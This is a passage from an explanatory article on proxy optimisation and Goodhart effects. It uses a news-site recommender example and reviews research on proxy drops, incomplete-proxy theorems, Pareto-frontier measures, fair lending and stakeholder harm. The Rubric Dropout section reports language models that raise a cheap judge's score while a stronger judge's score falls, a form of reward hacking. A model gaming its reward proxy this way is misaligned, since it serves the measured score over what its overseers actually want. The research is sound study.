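All four rows describe the same outcomes, so a team that chose its weights after seeing the results could report a large gain or a large loss. Neth observes that someone who doesn't know the right weights may simply add the quantities up, which makes the total itself a proxy. It helps to report the weights at which the conclusion changes. Here, the final outcome beats the baseline if w is below 1.23, and the five readings show a drop if w is above about 0.14. People who can't agree on an exact weight may still agree that it lies between those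 two figures.

### Normalised drop height

Karwowski and colleagues compare drops across different simulated worlds using normalised drop height. They rescale the true reward so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, then subtract the final value from the peak. (Their appendix reverses the subtraction, so drops are negative there.) On this scale, the news site's drop is 0.24/1.73, or 0.14.

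Their grids were up to 14 cells wide, some with a cliff to avoid, and their random worlds had up to 512 states. In each world they drew two random reward functions and treated the first as the true one. They then made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the second. They varied optimisation pressure in two ways. One method gives the program a bonus for behaving unpredictably, and pressure rises as the bonus shrinks. The other makes the program favour actions with higher expected proxy reward, and pressure rises as it favours them more consistently.

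The choice of method made little difference. Drops of any size count towards the 19.3% of cases, and small drops were much more common than large ones. Karwowski and colleagues also found that drops tended to be larger and begin earlier when the proxy was further from the true reward. But distance explained only about 8% of the variation in drop size, so it was a poor predictor for any single case.

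They explain the drops geometrically. The occupancy measure of each policy is a point in a many-sided shape, and each reward increases in a fixed direction across that shape. Inside the shape, the program can move directly toward higher proxy reward, and the true reward also rises if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the program reaches a face of the shape, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Similarly, all three groups in the news site example gain until the site is close to its limit, and then the people written about start to lose.

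The appendix compares normalised drop height with four measures that use the whole curve:

- the area under the true-reward curve before the peak, multiplied by the area after it
- how closely the true reward rises with pressure before the peak and falls with it afterwards
- the angles of straight lines fitted to the two sides of the peak
- the area between this curve and the one produced by optimising the true reward directly

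All five were highly correlated, so the researchers kept the simplest. They calculated the correlations only for curves whose drop came after the first 30% of the pressure range, and the measures can disagree on other curves. If the true reward climbs evenly from 0 to 1 at half pressure and then falls evenly back to 0, the first measure in the list gives 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. If the reward barely declines after the peak, the same measure gives nearly 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, so the curve with almost no damage gets the worse score.

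### A drop that a final score would miss

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured drops in the scores of language models trained on medical and scientific questions. During training, a cheap judge model checked each answer against a written list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one, about 20 times as expensive, both scored answers to a separate set of questions.

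For a model with 8 billion parameters, the stronger judge's medical score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The weaker judge's score kept rising and reached 72%. The science score fell much further than the medical score, by 21.5 points.

The researchers also tried leaving a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones every time. These are the stronger judge's science scores for the same model:

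| Criteria left out | Peak | Fall from peak by step 600 | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 21.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 18.0 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 16.4 | 57.4 |

Leaving out half the criteria raised the late average by 7 points and the peak by about 2. A team that trains for a fixed number of steps would benefit a great deal, but one that measures the true objective throughout and keeps the best version would gain much less.

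### When an incomplete proxy must cause a loss

Most proxies in the simulated worlds caused no drop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when a loss is certain. As in the news-site example, their model has limited resources and a proxy that omits some of the attributes people value. Pushing the omitted attributes to their lowest possible values does not necessarily mean a loss, since the news site ends with c at 0 and a total above the baseline.

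Their second theorem adds a condition. Suppose that, for every u, the set of feasible states with true utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction makes the state infeasible or lowers its true utility below u. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy and any u, fully optimising the proxy leaves true utility at or below u, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

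An example from Neth shows how much depends on that lowest value. People care about happiness x and beauty y, so the true objective is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Resources limit x and y to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Suppose both start at 2, for a total of 4. Neth sets the lowest possible y at 0, and the other rows change only that value.

| Lowest possible y | Final x | Final total | Change against baseline |
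|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | +0.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 | −1.70 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −9.68 |

Happiness cannot exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.32, so the optimiser gives up more and more beauty for almost no extra happiness.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it yields per unit of resource. They prove that, under some further assumptions, the set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows. On the news site, the sensitivity of a is 1/(2a), and likewise for b and c. At point 2, all three sensitivities are 0.91, so moving a little of the resource from one group to another hardly changes the total utility. At point 4, the sensitivity is 0.71 for readers and publishers but 5 for the people written about, so taking a little more of the resource from the people written about loses seven times as much utility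 as it adds elsewhere.

### Conditions for regret and for harm

Neth objects that compactness is too weak to guarantee harm, because a high enough lowest value can prevent harm, as in the first row of the table above. He also considers it too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a floor, even though a proxy can do damage when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two other conditions.

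- **Minimal Balance.** In every best attainable state, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest value. Maximising the proxy then leaves some regret.
- **Actual Balance.** Some omitted feature is above its lowest value at the start, and every attainable state where it is at its lowest is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then ends below the baseline.

The news site meets Minimal Balance, because the best attainable outcome gives 0.577 to the people it writes about. It does not meet Actual Balance, because the total can reach 1.41 with c at 0, above the baseline of 1.30. If the site had started at point 2, with a total of 1.65, it would have met both.

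A team can use Actual Balance as a check before it optimises anything. The team works out the best possible outcome with an omitted quantity at its minimum. If that outcome is worse than the present, maximising the proxy will eventually do harm. The team has to know what the proxy omits, and the result applies only if optimisation continues to the end. Neth stresses that the theory does not predict how soon the harm arrives.

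Marklund and colleagues derive a guaranteed loss even when true utility has a floor of −1 and a ceiling of 1. They calculate how much information about the true objective a proxy must contain if a very capable optimiser is to reach a safe value V. Let v be roughly the value that comes from optimising an unrelated objective (its average plus half a standard deviation). Let p be the highest probability with which the optimiser could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. The proxy then needs at least

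(1/p) · [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))] bits.

With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, this comes to 2.3 million bits, or only about 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be astronomically larger, because safe outcomes are much rarer than this and any particular outcome is very hard to bring about. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value, and argue that the requirement would probably still be huge.

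### When maximising a proxy is still the best choice

Discovering a loss afterwards does not prove that maximising the proxy was a mistake. *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a robot that earns reward for each turn it spends on the correct one of two squares. The robot considers the left square slightly more likely to be correct. Its best plan is to go left and stay there forever, because going back and forth would waste turns. This earns nothing if the right square is correct. Even so, someone who wanted the robot on the right would have agreed beforehand to let it stay on whichever square it considered more likely, if they did not yet know which one that would be.

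The news site's operators could be in a similar position. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that their choice of articles doesn't affect the people written about, so c should have a weight of 0, and a 20% chance that c should have a weight of 1.

| Policy | Regret if the weight is 0 | Regret if the weight is 1 | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise a + b | 0 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Maximise a + b + 0.2c | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
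| Give each group 0.577 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.21 |

The second policy has the lowest average regret, but maximising the proxy is nearly as good, and equal treatment is much worse. If the limit applied to a + b + c instead of the sum of squares, maximising the proxy would be the best policy.

According to the essay, the argument depends on the decision-maker weighing all the candidate objectives by their probability, putting them on comparable scales, and including any diminishing returns. The true objective must also be among the candidates, without a penalty for being complicated, which is the hardest condition to meet according to the essay. Operators who have never thought about the people in the articles are in effect certain that those people have a weight of 0, so the operators' average regret will be 0 however badly those people fare.

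### Scale and percentages

Change, drop and regret are all differences, so adding the same constant to every value leaves them unchanged. Yang and colleagues rely on this when they interpret their two judges' scores. If one judge is too generous by a constant amount, its whole curve shifts upward. This changes the gap between the judges but cannot make one curve fall while the other rises, so Yang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the size of the gap. A constant error in the proxy is also harmless because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, the proxy still ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does.

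Percentages are less robust because they depend on where the scale puts zero. The news site's gain of 0.11 is about 9% of its baseline total of 1.30. If the operators had measured each group's utility on a scale that started at 1 instead of 0, the totals would be 4.30 and 4.41, and the same gain would be under 3%. A percentage makes sense only if zero means none of what is being measured, as with deaths or money. Elo ratings have no such zero. The rewards in the traffic simulation were negative, which makes percentages even harder to interpret.

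Normalised drop height solves this problem by dividing the drop by the range between the worst and best possible values, but the result then depends on the worst case. If the lowest possible total on the news site were −10 rather than 0, the same drop would be 0.02 rather than 0.14. A team can instead divide the drop by the gain at the peak, which takes three readings and gives 0.24/0.35, or about two-thirds. This ratio becomes unreliable when the gain is small.

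### Averages, concave utilities and the worst-off group

The total or average of the groups' utilities counts a gain of 0.1 equally, whichever group receives it. A concave measure, such as the sum of the square roots or logarithms of the groups' utilities, gives more weight to a gain for a group that has little. A worst-case measure counts only the group with the lowest utility.

| Measure | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 | First below baseline |
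|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.30 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 1.41 | Never |
| Sum of square roots | 1.97 | 2.22 | 2.17 | 1.99 | 1.68 | Point 5 |
| Sum of logarithms | −2.53 | −1.79 | −2.04 | −3.02 | −∞ | Point 4 |
| Worst-off group | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | Point 3 |

All four measures peak at point 2, so any of them would show when the program went too far. The choice of measure does affect whether optimising appears to have been worth it, because the site ends up better than it began by the total but worse by the other three. Under the logarithm, a group with nothing counts as an infinite loss, which no gain elsewhere can make up for.

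No measurement can settle which row is right, because the choice depends on how much priority a group should have when it is doing badly. Neth proves that Actual Balance survives any transformation that keeps outcomes in the same order, so squaring the total could not turn a gain into a loss. Taking the square root of each group's utility before adding can turn a gain into a loss, because it can change which of two outcomes ranks higher.

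With a concave measure such as the square root, averaging utility within a group first makes an unequal group look better off than it is. Suppose half of the people written about have a utility of 1 and the other half have 0. The group's average is 0.5, and the square root of that is 0.71. If the team instead takes the square root for each person and then averages, the result is only 0.5.

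## Separating progress toward the Pareto frontier from harm to one party

The news site's total utility is higher than the baseline both at point 2, where every group has gained, and at point 5, where the people written about have nothing left. A team can tell such cases apart by comparing outcomes for each group and measuring how far each point lies from the Pareto frontier. Most of the measures for this come from multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with several goals.

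### Dominance

Write u = (u₁, …, uₘ) for the utilities of m groups. Outcome u dominates outcome v if nobody is worse off under u and somebody is better off:

uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every group i, and uᵢ > vᵢ for at least one.

The comparison needs no weights and no common scale between groups, but it leaves many pairs unranked. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) calls such pairs incomparable. On the news site, point 2 dominates the baseline. Points 3, 4 and 5 are incomparable with the baseline, because readers and publishers are better off and the people written about are worse off.

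With more groups, dominance becomes rarer. If each group were equally likely to gain or lose, independently of the others, the chance that no group loses would be 1 in 8 for three groups and about 1 in 1,000 for ten.

Leaving a group out has the opposite effect. If the operators count only readers and publishers, each of the five points dominates the one before it, so every step would pass even this strict test while the people written about lost everything.

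### Distances to the frontier

The frontier gap is the straight-line distance from an outcome to the nearest point on the frontier F:

gap(u) = min over f in F of ‖u − f‖.

The news site's frontier is part of a sphere with radius 1, so its gap is simply 1 − √(a² + b² + c²).

A team may have many outcomes to judge at once, such as the results of different settings. Generational distance is the average gap over a set S of outcomes:

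GD(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ over u in S of gap(u).

Tanabe and Ishibuchi (2020), in *An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions*, point out that this kind of measure gives a perfect score to any set of outcomes on the frontier, wherever they lie on it. It can also penalise a useful addition. A set containing only point 5 has a generational distance of 0, and adding point 2 raises this to 0.024, although the larger set still contains point 5.

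Inverted generational distance starts from the frontier instead. The team chooses reference points on the frontier and averages the distance from each one to the nearest outcome in S:

IGD(S) = (1/|F|) · Σ over f in F of (min over u in S of ‖u − f‖),

where F now stands for the chosen reference points. A set scores well only if it has something close to every part of the frontier. For a single outcome and a single reference point, the formula gives the distance to a target. On the news site, a natural target is the equal-shares optimum of 0.577 for each group.

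This measure can contradict dominance. Suppose the site moved from point 2 to the feasible point (0.62, 0.55, 0.55). Readers would gain and nobody would lose, but the distance to the target would grow from 0.047 to 0.058 because readers would have more than 0.577. The IGD+ variant counts only shortfalls, replacing ‖u − f‖ with √(Σ max(fᵢ − uᵢ, 0)²), so its distance would fall from 0.047 to 0.039.

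### The epsilon indicator and Pareto regret

The additive epsilon indicator is the smallest amount that a team would have to add to every group's utility to make one outcome at least as good as another. For outcomes u and v it is

ε(u, v) = max over i of (vᵢ − uᵢ).

When v is the baseline, a positive value is the largest loss any group has suffered. The value is 0.20 at point 3, 0.40 at point 4 and 0.50 at point 5. At point 2 it is −0.05, so every group has gained at least 0.05.

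To compare a set with the whole frontier, take the worst case over the frontier:

ε(S) = max over f in F of (min over u in S of ε(u, f)).

For a single outcome on the news site, this equals 1 minus the worst-off group's utility, because the frontier includes an outcome that gives that group a utility of 1 and the others 0.

Li and Yao (2017), in *Dominance Move*, criticise the epsilon indicator for counting only the largest shortfall. They compare two solutions scored on ten objectives, where lower is better. The first scores 0 on nine objectives and 1 on the last, while the second scores 1 on those nine and 0 on the last. The indicator is 1 whichever solution is compared with the other, although the first is better on nine of the ten objectives. Their measure, dominance move, adds up all the shortfalls, so the first solution has to move a distance of 1 to match the second on every objective,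 and the second has to move 9 to match the first.

Pareto regret also uses the largest shortfall, but from the nearest part of the frontier. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, calculate it as

r(u) = min over f in F of (max over i of max((fᵢ − uᵢ)/rangeᵢ, 0)),

where rangeᵢ is the difference between the highest and lowest utility observed for party i. If utilities run from 0 to 1, as on the news site, r(u) is the largest gain that every group could receive at once. At the baseline, each group could gain 0.142. Pareto regret is zero everywhere on the frontier, unlike the regret of the previous section, which is 0.32 at point 5.

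### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume measures the size of the region that a set of outcomes dominates. The team chooses a reference point r, normally worse for every group than any outcome under consideration. Each outcome u defines a box with corners at r and u, and

HV(S) = volume of the union of the boxes [r, u] over all u in S.

For a single outcome with r at zero, this is just the product a · b · c.

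Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) state in *The Hypervolume Indicator* that only measures based on hypervolume are known to improve strictly whenever one set dominates another. This requires a suitable reference point. With the reference at zero, the outcomes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.707, 0.707, 0) both have zero volume, although the second dominates the first. Karl and colleagues note that practitioners often use the nadir point, which takes the worst value of each objective on the frontier, or a point slightly beyond it.

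When neither of two solution sets dominates the other, the choice of reference point can determine which has the larger hypervolume. Li and Yao give an example with two sets, P and Q, and two objectives to be minimised. With the reference point at (11, 9), P has the larger hypervolume, 44 against 40. Moving the reference point to (10, 11), without changing either set, gives Q the larger hypervolume, 49 against 48.

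The same reversal is possible on the news site:

| Reference point | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every group | 0.080 | 0.166 | 0.131 | 0.049 | 0 |
| −2 for every group | 14.40 | 16.58 | 16.27 | 15.31 | 14.66 |
| The baseline | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the reference at zero, point 5 is far worse than the baseline. With the reference at −2, it is slightly better. If the reference is −R for every group, the volume is

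(R + a)(R + b)(R + c) = R³ + R²(a + b + c) + smaller terms,

so a distant reference point makes hypervolume rank outcomes almost as the total does. The order of the baseline and point 5 switches when R is about 1.14. A reference point at the baseline has a different use, because the volume is then positive only if every group has gained.

Teams also need to check which outcomes a reported hypervolume covers. If the operators keep every visited point in the set, the volume rises from 0.080 to 0.166, 0.206 and 0.212, then stays there. It can never fall, because adding an outcome cannot shrink the region already covered. This volume is useful for judging how well a search has explored the options, but it does not measure the harm done by the version now running.

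| Measure | Does it respect dominance? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier gap | Yes on the news site, but not always if the team knows only a few frontier points | Ignores position along the frontier |
| Generational distance | Not for sets of outcomes | Can penalise a useful addition |
| Inverted generational distance | No | Counts a gain beyond the target as an error |
| IGD+ | Weakly | Depends on the chosen reference points |
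| Epsilon indicator | Weakly | Counts only the largest shortfall |
| Pareto regret | Weakly, for single outcomes | Ignores position along the frontier |
| Hypervolume | Strictly, with a suitable reference point | Ranking of other pairs depends on that point |

Here "weakly" means that a dominating outcome never gets a worse score but may get the same one.

### All the measures on the same five points

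| Measure | Better if | Point 1 (baseline) | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier gap | Lower | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Pareto regret | Lower | 0.142 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Hypervolume, readers and publishers only | Higher | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Hypervolume, all three groups | Higher | 0.080 | 0.166 | 0.131 | 0.049 | 0 |
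| Epsilon against the whole frontier | Lower | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Distance to the equal-shares optimum | Lower | 0.262 | 0.047 | 0.301 | 0.508 | 0.606 |
| Total utility | Higher | 1.30 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 1.41 |

All seven measures improve between points 1 and 2. After that, the first three continue to improve and the other four get worse.

The frontier gap and Pareto regret keep falling because the program leaves fewer of the site's resources unused, until none are unused at point 5. Both measures would also be zero if the site gave everything to the people written about and nothing to readers or publishers.

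The two hypervolumes differ only in whether they include the people written about. With the reference point at zero, the hypervolume over the other two groups is a · b, which rises with the proxy. Including the people written about multiplies this by c, so the volume approaches zero as c does. Hypervolume ranks the five points in the same order as the sum of logarithms in the previous section, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms.

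Point 5 is better than the baseline by total utility but worse by distance to equal shares. Readers and publishers have gained a combined 0.614 and the people written about have lost 0.50, so the total is up by 0.11. The distance more than doubles because it measures how unequal the outcome is as well as how much there is to share. It also penalises readers' and publishers' utility above 0.577, but this explains little of the change. If the distance counted only shortfalls, it would still rise from 0.262 to 0.577.

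### Movement toward the frontier and along it

Each step can be split into movement toward the frontier and movement along it. In the following table, movement toward the frontier is the decrease in the gap. Movement along it is the distance, measured along the frontier, between the frontier points nearest to the start and end of the step.

| Step | Toward the frontier | Along the frontier | Combined gain of readers and publishers | Change for the people written about |
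|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.198 | 0.11 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.028 | 0.30 | +0.22 | −0.25 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.015 | 0.21 | +0.08 | −0.20 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | +0.014 | −0.10 |

The first step is mostly progress toward the frontier. It also moves the site slightly in favour of readers and publishers, but the site was far enough from the frontier for everyone to gain. The three later steps together narrow the gap to the frontier by only 0.047 and move the site 0.62 along it, at the expense of the people written about.

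Between points 2 and 3, the people written about lose 1.1 units for each unit that readers and publishers gain. They lose 2.5 units per unit gained in the next step and about 7 in the last.

A position on the frontier also implies a set of weights. On this frontier, maximising a weighted total gives each party utility in proportion to its weight. Point 4 lies almost on the frontier, with 0.70 for readers and 0.10 for the people written about. Someone who defends it as the best outcome therefore values a gain for the people written about at one-seventh of the same gain for readers. At point 3 the implied weight is nearly a half, and at point 5 it is zero. Karl and colleagues warn that this reasoning can fail on other frontiers. If part of a frontier curves inward, no set of weights leads to the outcomes there.

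Because the gap and the groups' changes can point in opposite directions, it makes sense to report them together:

| Point | Frontier gap | Readers | Publishers | People written about | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.047 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.05 | Dominates |
| 3 | 0.020 | +0.26 | +0.26 | −0.20 | Incomparable |
| 4 | 0.005 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.40 | Incomparable |
| 5 | 0 | +0.31 | +0.31 | −0.50 | Incomparable |

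The report should also name the groups that the frontier leaves out. Without the "People written about" column, the last column would read "Dominates" in every row.

Measurements contain noise, so a strict dominance check can fail because of a tiny measured loss. A team can decide beforehand the largest loss it will ignore, then check, for each group, whether the data rule out a larger one. It should not treat a group as unharmed merely because there are too few data to detect a loss.

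### Frontiers estimated from data

The news site's frontier comes from a formula. A real team usually has to build one from the best outcomes it has found, so an outcome may appear to be on the frontier only because the team hasn't found a better one yet. When it does, the estimated gap grows even if the system has not changed. To compare gaps over time, the team has to recalculate the old ones against the new frontier.

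Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) show in *First-See-Then-Design* how strongly a Pareto frontier depends on what is measured. They studied decisions such as whether to grant a loan. The decision-maker might be a bank, whose utility is profit. Applicants have their own utilities, and a hypothetical social planner judges how fairly those are spread across groups.

One study began with the usual frontier between a model's accuracy and a fairness measure based on its predictions. It then used German credit data to calculate what the policies on that frontier would mean for profit and for the applicants. Those policies covered only a small part of the possible trade-offs between profit and fairness to applicants, and many were not on the frontier between those two outcomes. Searching directly for good trade-offs between the two found better policies.

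The bank's utility also depended on the definition of fairness. If the planner looked only at the worse-off group, the bank could keep about 98% of its maximum utility with separate rules for each group. If the planner wanted no difference between groups, the bank kept less than 75%. Neither axis measures how well applicants do overall, and a difference between groups can be removed by making the better-off group worse off, so a point on that frontier may still be bad for applicants.

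The frontier also depends on which policies are permitted. Gupta and colleagues compared fixed cut-offs with rules that partly randomise decisions for applicants near the cut-off. They divided each hypervolume by that of an ideal outcome, so that 1 is the maximum. On one set of loan data, with one rule for all applicants and equality between groups as the aim, randomising raised the figure from 0.02 to 0.31. Policies on the fixed cut-off frontier were efficient only among fixed cut-offs. On hospital data, the fixed cut-offs scored 0.97 on the patients used to select them and 0.16 on new patients, so a team should check its frontier on fresh data. The researchers assigned the utilities in all these tests, and different values could move the frontiers.

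In one case in *GTAlign*, frontier measures improved while one party's average score fell. Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model to answer questions, with one score for the user's welfare and another for the model's. The user's score rewards good answers without long waits. The model's score is also constructed, and 40% of it depends on whether the model reasons in a prescribed format, so it does not represent a stakeholder in the ordinary sense. The following results are for a set of partly ambiguous questions.

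| | Trained on the user's score | Trained on both scores |
|---|---|---|
| User's welfare | 0.735 | 0.656 |
| Model's welfare | 0.500 | 0.816 |
| Hypervolume | 0.258 | 0.381 |
| Average Pareto regret | 0.095 | 0.088 |

The model trained on both scores did better than the other model for both parties on 183 of 300 questions and worse for both on 37. On the remaining 80, each model was better for one party. Its users were still worse off on average, but neither hypervolume nor the count of dominated answers shows this. The same model's hypervolume was 0.381, 0.598 or 0.231 depending on which model it was compared with, probably because the worst and best results in each comparison set the reference point and the scale. Hypervolumes are therefore meaningful only within one comparison.

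Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, examine similar problems in recommender systems. They consider how well recommendations suit users, which they call relevance, and how evenly the system spreads attention across items, which they call fairness. Their measure is the distance to a chosen point on the frontier between the two. A weight α determines the point, and α = 0.5 selects the midpoint. In one of their illustrations, this gives a different winner from the plain average:

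| Model | Average of relevance and fairness (higher is better) | Distance to the frontier's midpoint (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, the fairest | 0.55 | 0.582 |
| B, the most relevant | 0.425 | 0.578 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.376 |

Rampisela and colleagues tested four recommenders and three methods of reordering recommendations for fairness on six real datasets. Existing measures had no consistent relationship with the new distance, and the mismatch was greater on larger datasets. They conclude that existing measures are unreliable substitutes for evaluation based on the frontier.

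But the disagreement does not prove that the average is wrong. Their measure resembles the news site's distance to equal shares. It penalises a system on the frontier for being far from the chosen balance, so it depends on a judgement about what that balance should be. Someone who cared mainly about fairness could reasonably choose model A. A team that uses their measure should therefore report both α and the frontier gap without any target. Neither would reveal harm to people whose interests are not on either axis, such as the subjects of recommended articles.

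### When people respond to the policy

An outcome on the frontier today may not stay there, because people react to decisions. Suppose people whom the news site treats badly stop talking to journalists. For each 0.10 these people have lost since the baseline, readers and publishers later lose 0.04 each. Point 4 then becomes (0.54, 0.54, 0.10) and point 5 becomes (0.507, 0.507, 0). Point 2 remains at 0.55 for everyone, so it now dominates both. Readers and publishers would have been better off if the program had stopped at point 2.

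Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, analyse this problem for lending. A lender sets a minimum credit score for each of two groups. Each policy minimises

(1 − λ) · lender's loss + λ · unfairness,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on fairness. In the main version, unfairness is the rejection rate of the group that fares worse. Every λ gives a policy on the frontier for the current population. After the loans, scores rise for people who repay and fall for those who default, and the same policy then faces the changed population.

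A fairer policy can now be better for the lender too. In one setting, a default costs the lender 5 and a repaid loan earns 1, so a loan breaks even on average when the chance of repayment is 5/6. If repaying raises a borrower's chance of repaying the next loan from 5/6 to 90%, that next loan is worth 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 5 = 0.40 on average. The borrower repays the first loan with probability 5/6, so making it brings an expected future gain of 0.33. Rejecting the same person brings no such gain, because rejected applicants cannot improve their scores in this model.

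Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a larger fairness weight dominates a range of small ones, including zero, after deployment. A lender that chooses a weight in this range makes one side worse off without benefiting the other.

They estimated the size of the range with US credit-score data for white and Black borrowers, simulating 500,000 applicants and 200 fairness weights. A default lowered a score by 150 points and a rejection by 50.

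| Score gain from repaying | Fairness weights dominated after deployment | Minimum score for Black applicants at the end of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the minimum was about 655. The minimum for white applicants did not change over these ranges.

The result depends on how the team defines fairness. When fairness meant equalising the two groups' rejection rates, the lender also raised the minimum for white applicants, from around 600 to 700 at a fairness weight of about 0.4. Because white applicants were the large majority, the lender lost more on them than it gained on the other group, and its loss was lowest with no weight on fairness.

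An apparent gain for the lender can also come from harming borrowers. In another test, a default lowered an applicant's score, while repayment and rejection left it unchanged. The researchers measured the lender's loss by counting wrong decisions, with bad loans and missed good ones weighted equally. When an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, either decision is wrong half the time. If a default cuts that chance to, say, 10%, rejecting the applicant next time is wrong only 10% of the time. The simulated lender's accuracy therefore improved as Black applicants became less likely to repay. The improvement disappeared when the researchers instead measured profit and loss on the loans actually made.

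The fairness measure has a similar weakness because it treats every accepted application as a benefit. If repaying adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 150, a loan lowers the expected score whenever the chance of repayment is below two-thirds. A lender that accepts many such applicants reduces measured unfairness while lowering their average credit score.

Valdrighi and colleagues follow the population for only one round and simplify by using fixed score changes. They also compare only policies that were on the original frontier, some of which set separate thresholds by race, which the law may forbid. A real lender therefore can't use their weights as a guide. The theory does give a team a reason to measure every party again after people have had time to respond, and to include policies the team had rejected as too costly.

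### When moving along the frontier is a legitimate choice

Rejecting every outcome that fails to dominate the baseline would be a mistake, because it would let each group veto any change that harmed it, however unfair the baseline was. If the news site had previously deleted any article on request, a politician could have used that policy to hide corruption. Ending it would make the politician worse off, but many people would still support the change. Once a system is on the Pareto frontier, the only remaining choice is which party should have more.

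Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend showing the stakeholders the whole frontier before anyone picks a policy. Their aim is to let people discuss the available trade-offs, without prescribing one as best. For that discussion to be informed, the people proposing a move along the frontier have to disclose:

- which groups the frontier covers, and which affected groups it leaves out
- how much each group gains or loses against the baseline
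- what other outcomes were available, especially any that dominate the baseline
- what weights or definition of fairness led to the choice, and who chose them
- which kinds of policy the search included, and how it assumed people would respond

The operators of the news site could argue honestly for point 3, but they would have to tell the people written about that they would lose 0.20 against the baseline, that point 2 would have left everybody better off than before, and that choosing point 3 gives their interests a little under half the weight of the readers'. Those people could then object or ask for something in return.

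No such case can be made for how the program reached point 5. The operators had almost no data on the people written about, so nobody decided that the last 0.014 gain in utility for readers and publishers was worth a loss of 0.10 for those people.

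## Measuring harm to each stakeholder

To avoid overlooking a party, as the news site's operators did, a team can work through five steps before it starts optimising:

1. List everyone the system affects, including people who never use it.
2. Choose a measure for each party and a baseline to compare it with.
3. Set the largest loss to tolerate for each party.
4. Sample enough of each party to detect a loss of that size.
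5. Report every party separately, together with the worst-off group and the individuals who lost most.

### Listing the people affected

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people affected by a recommender system into six types. The news-site entries in this table are invented.

| Type | Relation to the system | On the news site | Possible measure |
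|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Receive the recommendations | Readers | Ratings a few days after reading |
| Providers | Supply the items | Publishers | Audience and revenue |
| Upstream | Depend on the providers | Freelance reporters | Fees and commissions |
| Downstream | Feel the effects of what consumers choose | Patients of a doctor who reads health news | Surveys of patients |
| System | Runs the platform | The site's owner | Subscriptions |
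| Third parties | Have no direct contact, but have an interest or feel the effects | People written about | Upheld complaints, interviews |

In Burke and colleagues' examples, a songwriter is upstream of the performer whose track a music service recommends, and children are downstream of a teacher who picks their books from a list of recommendations. Typical research datasets contain little or nothing about anyone except consumers, so a team usually has to collect data on the other stakeholders itself.

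Burke and colleagues suggest starting with the organisation that runs the system. Its staff know where the items come from, and its lawyers can identify the relevant regulators. Interviews with consumers and providers can then reveal other affected groups. Once further participants raise no new values, goals or uses, the team has probably interviewed enough people. It then chooses measures for each group and asks some members whether those measures distinguish good results from bad ones.

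Each of these measures is also a proxy. For musicians, Burke and colleagues propose counting the new listeners who play a recommended song to the end, then dividing by the size of the musician's existing audience. A low score suggests the recommendations are reaching few new fans, but a high score does not prove the audience is growing. Their worked examples are all hypothetical, so they do not show how often this kind of consultation uncovers a harm that developers would have missed.

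### Baselines and tolerable losses

A single baseline rarely works for every stakeholder. If the news site keeps its old ranking program running for a random half of its visitors, it can compare readers in the two halves. That comparison does not work for the people written about, because both halves may see the same article. For them, the site could pick articles at random, rank those with the old program for every visitor, and compare complaints per article with those for the remaining articles.

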